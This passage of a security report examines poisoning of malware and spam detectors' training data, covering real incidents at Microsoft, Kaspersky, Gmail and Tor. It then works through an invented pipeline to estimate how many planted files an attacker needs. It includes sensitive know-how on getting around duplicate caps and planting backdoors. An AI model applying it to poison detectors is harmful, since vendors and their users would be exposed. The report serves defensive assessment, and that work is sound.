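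From 29 April, a second wave brought about 2,000 junk files. They seemed designed to exploit a weakness in one type of signature that could let an unrelated program match a signature written for a junk file. The wave almost caused another false alarm. Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was studying the industry's automation to prepare for an attack on a chosen program, but they label these goals as assumptions. They searched the previous three months for such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

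Two of the altered files also reached the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that rates antivirus products. Vendors had given samples to pooling services, which supplied both testers and other vendors. A product that correctly ignored the files could therefore have lost marks for missing malware. An operator who buys a test set should trace its sources as carefully as those of the training data.

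Microsoft responded by detecting altered clean files automatically and allowing only a narrower kind of signature for them. It also proposed that companies sharing samples state where each one came from. None of the 300 clean files or 2,000 junk files had ever turned up on a customer's computer. A pipeline could treat a file's absence from customers' computers as a warning sign, although Batchelder and Jia caution that an attacker can also fake reports from those machines. The attacks did not stop at once. According to a Microsoft report reposted by Secure Hunter (2014), a later altered file raised the company's measure of the impact of wrong detections from about one in a million to one in 100,000.

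Kaspersky was affected earlier, in November 2012, when its products flagged the Steam games client, Mail.ru's games centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, writes that his company had received slightly altered copies of these programs for several months through VirusTotal and similar channels, and had stored several dozen of them in its malware database. The false alarms started only when the programs' owners released new versions, which the system compared with the stored copies and classified as malicious.

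That delay shows a gap in one of the checks an operator can run before releasing a new detector. Testing the detector on a list of important programs would have missed this problem if the list held only the current versions. The operator would also have to test each new version, ideally before its publisher released it to customers.

Other companies told Reuters about similar files. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, which stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came in early 2013. Avast found altered network drivers in versions for several languages.

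The Microsoft and Kaspersky incidents are the closest known parallels to the laboratory attacks on a single program. Outsiders planted samples, automated systems labelled them malicious, and customers then received false alarms on genuine software. The samples changed a set of automatically written signatures at Microsoft and a database used for comparison at Kaspersky. Neither company reported that a statistical model had learned from the altered files. The Microsoft case therefore resembles the attacks on Polygraph, which also wrote rules automatically from suspicious samples, more than it resembles the attacks on boosted trees or neural networks.

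### The accusation against Kaspersky

Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported an accusation by two former Kaspersky employees, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. They claimed the company had secretly altered common programs to look infected and uploaded them to VirusTotal, so that rivals would flag the genuine versions. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that the campaign lasted more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013. They also said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he believed were copying his products.

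Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and described its 2010 experiment as a single, public test with harmless files. When Reuters later asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources, the company replied in a second statement (Kaspersky Lab, 2015) that the emails might not be legitimate.

The public evidence does not establish who was responsible. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. According to SecurityWeek, a manager at the security company Symantec wrote on Twitter that his company had investigated the attacks without finding the culprit, and that it did not suspect Kaspersky. Hawes doubted that a vendor would gain much, because only a false alarm on a very important file would seriously damage a rival's reputation. Avast's chief operating officer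 suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

The evidence that somebody deliberately altered the files is much stronger, because fragments of several vendors' detection patterns don't end up inside hundreds of clean programs by accident.

### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018), who worked on defences against abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to make a filter more lenient by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google recorded at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

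The channel here was user reports, which, unlike honeypots, let an attacker influence the label. The aim is also clearer than in the ransomware case, since a coordinated group has little other reason to report masses of spam as legitimate mail. But Bursztein calls these episodes attempts and does not report whether Gmail's model changed. He recommends caps on each user's reports and checks before release, much like those for malware detectors. These recommendations show that Google took the threat seriously, but not how often such attacks succeed.

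### Forged scans that reached honeypots

In October 2024, an attacker sent network scans that falsely listed Tor relays as the sender. Relays are volunteers' computers that pass encrypted traffic along in Tor, an anonymity network. Automated systems that received the scans sent complaints to the companies hosting the relays. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed no effect.

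The traffic reached honeypots. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) claims that the attacker specifically targeted them, along with networks that send abuse complaints. Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who analysed the traffic, wrote on his site delroth only that the scan was hitting such systems. A wide scan would reach honeypots anyway, so the attacker may not have known where they were.

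The two accounts also differ on what was sent. Osservatorio Nessuno describes failed login attempts, whereas gus describes SYN packets, which are only the first step in opening a connection. gus's account fits the method better, since a sender with a forged address can't complete a login.

In NANOG's *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, Bourdon blamed much of the trouble on one company. He wrote that it complained to the owner of any address that sent a SYN packet to its remote-login port, and accused it of making no attempt to filter out forged addresses. Connection records are labelled this way by default. Another operator in the discussion recalled that people had sold the trick on criminal forums a couple of years earlier, as a way to get a victim's internet provider to cut them off.

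gus believes that the attacker wanted to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists. The apparent culprits gave a different reason on a blog, claiming that they wanted to punish distributors of child abuse images. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, who investigated the attack, did not believe them, according to OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election*. The Tor Project announced on 7 November that the source had been found and shut down, but an operator replied on a Tor Project mailing list (2024) that their own traps were still receiving forged packets.

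Honeypot operators had seen forged scans before. Rapid7 (2020) examined scans with forged sender addresses that its honeypots had recorded since January of that year. Many addresses appeared only once, while others seemed to have sent hundreds of thousands of packets.

The Tor case shows that false honeypot records can cause harm even when no detector is trained on them. Training a detector of hostile addresses on those records would have led it to treat Tor relays as hostile, though nobody has reported that this happened. An operator can prevent this by ignoring a sender's address unless the sender completed the handshake that opens a connection, but this also excludes genuine scans that never complete the handshake.

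### Why confirmed cases may be missing

The table compares the incidents, leaving out the vendors' own experiments.

| Incident | Channel | What was planted | Effect reported | Evidence of intent | Trained model shown to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2012 | Upload service and sharing between vendors | Altered copies of well-known programs | False alarms on three programs | Deliberate alteration, motive unknown | No, a malware database changed |
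| Microsoft, 2013 | Upload service and sharing between vendors | Clean files with signature fragments | False alarms on three programs | Deliberate alteration, motive unknown | No, automatic signatures changed |
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | User reports | Spam reported as "not spam" | None given | Strong evidence of an attempt to weaken the filter | No |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Upload service | Machine-made variants | Several vendors applied the family label | None | No |
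| Tor relays, 2024 | Honeypots and intrusion detection systems | Scans with forged senders | Complaints, a few relays offline | Deliberate forgery, motive disputed | No |

None of these incidents involved a honeypot delivering a planted sample to a training set. A more recent case that Trend Micro submitted to MITRE's catalogue involves data poisoning of a cloud-hosted model. Trend Micro presents it as an example of attacks on AI infrastructure, so it is a poor guide to what an outsider can achieve by sending samples to a honeypot.

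Perhaps few people try to poison detectors through honeypots, since uploading files is easier and whoever targeted Microsoft did so anonymously. Someone who only wants their malware to get through can often alter the malware itself, which takes less effort than corrupting a detector and works sooner.

Such attacks may also happen without anyone noticing. Most of the incidents in the table were discovered because they caused a disturbance, such as calls from angry customers, complaints to hosting companies or a sudden rise in reports. A backdoor that hides one attacker's malware would cause none of these. Detectors sometimes miss malware anyway, so the victim would have little reason to search the training data for a cause. If a planted file entered through a partner's honeypot and the partner did not pass on its origin, the company that trained on it would see an ordinary shared sample.

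Even companies that notice an attack may say little about it. Vendors discussed the 2012 and 2013 incidents at a private meeting in Berlin. Batchelder told Reuters that he had instructed his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought fixing the industry's reliance on trust mattered more. AVG's former technology chief spoke to Reuters roughly two years after the last wave of bad samples.

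A simple calculation shows how much the silence can prove. If each attack has a chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that *N* independent attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − *d*)^*N*

For attacks that cause obvious false alarms, *d* might be 50%, and the chance that ten of them would all stay hidden is about 1 in 1,000. For a quiet backdoor, *d* might be 5%, and that chance rises to about 60%. These values are guesses, but the contrast does not depend on their exact size. The lack of a known honeypot case is therefore fair evidence against frequent, disruptive attacks through that channel, but almost no evidence against a few quiet ones.

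## A worked assessment of one pipeline

Recorded incidents provide little evidence about quiet attacks, so an assessor has to work from the pipeline itself. This example uses an invented pipeline with invented rates. The pipeline trains on 400,000 clean samples from several sources, one of which is a set of honeypots. The honeypots' operator labels each captured sample as malicious unless it matches a list of known software.

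### From files sent to samples in training

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *n* is the number of distinct samples the attacker sends.
- *c* is the fraction of them that the honeypots capture and store.
- *l* is the fraction of captured samples that receive the label the attacker needs.
- *s* is the fraction of those that survive duplicate removal, filtering and selection.

The number of poisoned samples that reach training is

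*x* = *n* × *c* × *l* × *s*

and the poisoning share is *x* / (400,000 + *x*). The three rates put numbers on the first three conditions for a feasible attack, and the fourth is met if *x* is large enough. The formula doesn't show whether the detector will then err as intended, or whether the result is worth the cost.

To find the cost of a given share *p*, the assessor works backwards:

*x* = 400,000 × *p* / (1 − *p*), and *n* = *x* / (*c* × *l* × *s*)

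Suppose *c* = 0.3, *l* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1. The product is 0.027, so about one file in 37 gets through.

| Attacker's aim | Poisoning share | Samples in training | Files sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm on one program | 0.015% | 60 | 2,200 |
| General damage | 1% | 4,040 | 150,000 |
| Backdoor, with poison labelled benign | 4% | 16,700 | No figure |

The first two shares come from Lan and colleagues' false-label experiments, and the third from the most restricted backdoor attacker that Severi and colleagues tested. A 1% share did little harm to most of Lan and colleagues' models, so even 150,000 files might help the attacker very little.

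The backdoor has no figure in the last column because it needs samples labelled benign, and these honeypots never supply them. Its *l* is therefore zero, and no number of files is enough. The 0.9 is the chance that a capture is labelled malicious, so using it here would give about 617,000 files, the number needed to plant 16,700 samples with the wrong label. To estimate the files needed for the backdoor, the assessor needs separate values of *c*, *l* and *s* for whichever channel supplies the benign data. If several channels can supply the right label, the assessor calculates *x* for each and adds the results.

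### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of this table changes one rate and leaves the other two as they were.

| Rate changed | New value | Files for a 0.015% share | Files for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,200 | 150,000 |
| Capture, *c* | 0.03 | 22,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Capture, *c* | 1 | 670 | 45,000 |
| Useful label, *l* | 0.5 | 4,000 | 270,000 |
| Useful label, *l* | 1 | 2,000 | 135,000 |
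| Selection, *s* | 0.01 | 22,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Selection, *s* | 1 | 220 | 15,000 |

Cutting any one of the rates to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many files. But the rates differ in how much worse they could get for the defender. The labelling rate is already so high that raising it to 100% would save the attacker only 10% of the files, while getting every labelled sample selected would save 90%. If the assessor has time to measure only one rate carefully, it should be the selection rate, *s*.

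The amount of poison needed is at least as uncertain as the rates. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, 0.015% was five near-copies of one app in a training set of about 33,000. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned samples, the attacker needs 60 in the larger invented set. If it depends on the number, five are still enough, and the attacker has to send only about 185 files. If the number also determines the effect of the 1% attack, the attacker would need 328 samples in training and would have to send about 12,000 files.

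Chance also matters with such small numbers, because *x* is only an average. If each file has an independent 2.7% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 185 has a 56% chance of planting at least five. They would have to send about 340 to be 95% sure of planting at least five.

### Adding a cap

Suppose the operator now allows at most 50 samples from any cluster of similar files into the training set. The attack on one program relies on near-copies, which would probably form a single cluster. Fifty samples are 0.0125% of the training set, just below the 0.015% that the attack is assumed to need. If the share matters, the cap therefore narrowly stops the attack. If five samples are enough, the cap has no effect.

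The cap of 50 samples per cluster hardly hinders an attack meant to do general damage. That attack can use any harmless programs, and 4,040 unrelated ones would fall into thousands of clusters. Even an attacker who makes variants of a smaller set of originals needs only 81 clusters.

Someone targeting one program could also split 60 near-copies into two clusters of 30. How hard that is depends on what the operator compares. If the operator compares whole files, putting different filler in each copy may be enough. If the operator compares the detector's features, the copies have to differ in those too, and may then no longer resemble the target closely enough for the attack to work. Lan and colleagues changed only one feature or value per variant, so their results don't show how well more distant copies would work.

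The similarity measure also needs testing. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), which describes a dataset of malware from organised hacking groups, includes a test collection of 1,181 programs in 221 sets. The programs in each set do the same thing but differ in small ways, such as extra instructions that have no effect. Each program has its own cryptographic hash, so a cap based on exact hashes would treat all 1,181 as unrelated.

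The result also depends on where in the pipeline the operator applies the cap. If the operator applies it when files arrive, before labelling and selection, a full cluster of 50 files contributes an average of only 4.5 training samples (50 × 0.9 × 0.1). But if the count resets every week, the attacker can refill the cluster each time and plant 60 samples in about 13 weeks.

A much lower cap would stop smaller attacks but discard more genuine malware. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), a study of Android datasets, reports that about 70% of the malware had fewer than ten near-identical samples. A cap of four would cut into many of those groups, which a cap of 50 would leave intact. Even so, some genuine clusters have more than 50 samples. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*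 (2026) found one malware class whose 142 samples all belonged to a single near-duplicate cluster. A cap of 50 would discard 92 of them.

### Where the product misleads

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the assessor measures each one on the samples that survived the previous step. Otherwise the product can be badly wrong. Suppose a different pipeline uses antivirus votes to label files, and half the captured files contain a known malicious fragment. Only those files get the malicious label. The ingestion filter then stops every file with the fragment and admits a fifth of the others. Measured separately on all captured files, *l* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, so their product implies that 5% of captured files will poison the training set. In fact none will, because the filter stops every file that has the malicious label the attacker needs.

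The ingestion filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested kept 84.5% of clean data, which suggests a high *s* for harmless programs. But if the filter's three detectors all classify a planted harmless program as benign, it enters with a benign label and can't cause the false alarm the attacker wants.

The formula also treats *s* as constant, although it should fall as near-duplicates accumulate. Suppose the attacker's tool can produce only 1,000 recognisably different kinds of file, all equally likely. The pipeline keeps one file of each kind and selects a tenth of those for training. If *m* captured files have the useful label, the expected number of kinds among them is about

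1,000 × (1 − e^(−*m*/1,000))

If the attacker sends 2,200 files, about 600 are captured and labelled, and they cover about 450 kinds. About 45 samples reach training instead of 60, so the effective *s* is 0.075. The attacker can still reach 60 by sending about 3,400 files. If the attacker sends 150,000 files, all 1,000 kinds arrive but only 100 samples reach training, and the effective *s* is 0.0025. A 1% share is then out of reach, however many files the attacker sends. A fixed quota for honeypot samples would also cap *x*.

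An assessor who tests the pipeline with a few dozen files would miss this effect and could greatly overestimate how many samples a large attack would plant, so the test should include batches of different sizes.

The required shares are the least transferable part of the calculation, because they come from other data and models. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), for example, makes its main comparison at a poison rate of 1%. One of its training sets holds 208,000 Windows programs, so 1% of the whole set would be 2,080 files, compared with 6,000 in Severi and colleagues' training set and 4,040 in the invented one. Testing a backdoor only at 1% doesn't establish the lowest rate at which it would work.

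### What public figures can replace

Public honeypot studies give some idea of normal intake. The table shows that a very large number of connections can yield few distinct files.

| Study | Period | Activity recorded | Distinct files |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices?* | 12 months | 17.3 million hits | 236 downloaded |
| Munteanu and colleagues, 2023 | 15 months | 402 million sessions | 64,004 created or changed |
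| Munteanu and colleagues, 2025 | 33 months | 546 million sessions | 16,257 downloaded |

The first row is for the small deployment of remote-login honeypots in *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices?* (2021). The other two rows describe the same network of 221 honeypots in 55 countries. *Fifteen Months in the Life of a Honeyfarm* (Munteanu, Saidi and colleagues, 2023) counted every distinct piece of file content that visitors created or modified. One of these accounted for 25.7 million sessions but would be one training sample after duplicates were removed. *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait* (Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) looked at files that intruders downloaded, which probably explains its lower count over a longer period.

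These volumes make the 1% attack look much less plausible. At *c* = 0.3, sending 150,000 files would put about 45,000 in storage, nearly three times the number of downloads the 221 honeypots recorded in 33 months. An operator who monitors intake should notice that. The 0.015% attack would add about 670 files, roughly six weeks of normal downloads for the large network. Spread over a year, they might pass as ordinary variation in that network, but they would nearly quadruple the small deployment's annual total. An attacker who needs only five samples in training would add about 56 stored files, which the large network's operator could easily overlook.

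Appearing at only one honeypot wouldn't make a planted file stand out either. In the 2023 study, more than 60% of distinct file contents turned up at just one honeypot, and no honeypot collected more than 5% of the total. An operator who accepted only files found at several honeypots would lose most of the collection.

The 2025 study also gives a rough capture rate of 20%. Intruders tried to run a file in about 15 million sessions, and the honeypots had recorded that file in about 3 million of them. The researchers suspect that many of the missing files came by transfer methods that the honeypot software does not imitate. Others may never have arrived, because badly configured attack programs can try to run a file they failed to deliver.

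This 20% is a poor substitute for *c*. It counts sessions instead of distinct files, and it changed a great deal over time, as the sessions with a recorded file fell from more than 100,000 a month in 2022 to about 5,000 from 2023. It describes intruders who did not want to be recorded, whereas someone planting files would choose a transfer method that the honeypot supports. The network also stores only a hash of each file. A detector can't learn from a hash, so *c* would be zero for this network unless the operator obtained the files some other way.

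The public figures on *l* mainly show how often malware databases have no record of a captured file. Malware databases recognised fewer than 700 of the 16,257 downloaded files, and in the 2023 study VirusTotal had information on fewer than 1,000 of the 64,004 file contents. A missing record may only mean that nobody has submitted the file. If a pipeline treats it as a clean result, it will label most of its captures benign, and it will then be possible to put a price on the backdoor that had none in the first table.

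*Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that about 40% of the apps in one Android malware research dataset and 41% in another were duplicates, with different names but the same internal structure. If duplicate removal took out 40% of planted files and the pipeline kept all the rest, *s* would be 0.6, and a 0.015% share would require about 370 files. The real *s* could be much lower if the planted files are near-copies, which are far more alike than average malware samples, or higher if they are unrelated harmless programs, which are less alike. Only a test on the pipeline itself can determine *s*.

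### The assessor's checklist

The assessor can collect the following answers with harmless marked files in an isolated copy of the pipeline.

| What to measure | Answer that marks the pipeline as exposed |
|---|---|
| Which label each channel gives an unconfirmed file | Malicious by default, or benign when no antivirus record exists |
| *c*, for each transfer method the honeypots support | The honeypots store complete files from unknown senders, and nobody has measured the rate |
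| *l*, among captured harmless files | Most receive the malicious label and keep it |
| *s*, among labelled files, for small and large batches of near-copies and of unrelated programs | Near-copies pass as often as unrelated files, or *s* stays constant as the batch grows |
| The smallest number of planted samples that changes a verdict, at several training-set sizes | *x* reaches that number at a volume the attacker could afford |
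| Where the cluster cap applies, what it compares and when it resets | It compares exact hashes, resets every week, or allows more samples than the smallest successful attack needs |
| Normal weekly intake of distinct files from each channel | The files needed for an attack would fit within ordinary variation |
| Who can add to the benign data | Anyone can, through an upload service or relabelled captures |
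| Whether each new detector is tested on important programs before release | No test, or a test only on old versions |

An attacker could cause a false alarm on a chosen program if the pipeline labels harmless captures as malicious, accepts enough near-copies of the program to change the verdict, and releases detectors without testing them on that program. The risk of a backdoor depends mainly on who can add to the benign data.
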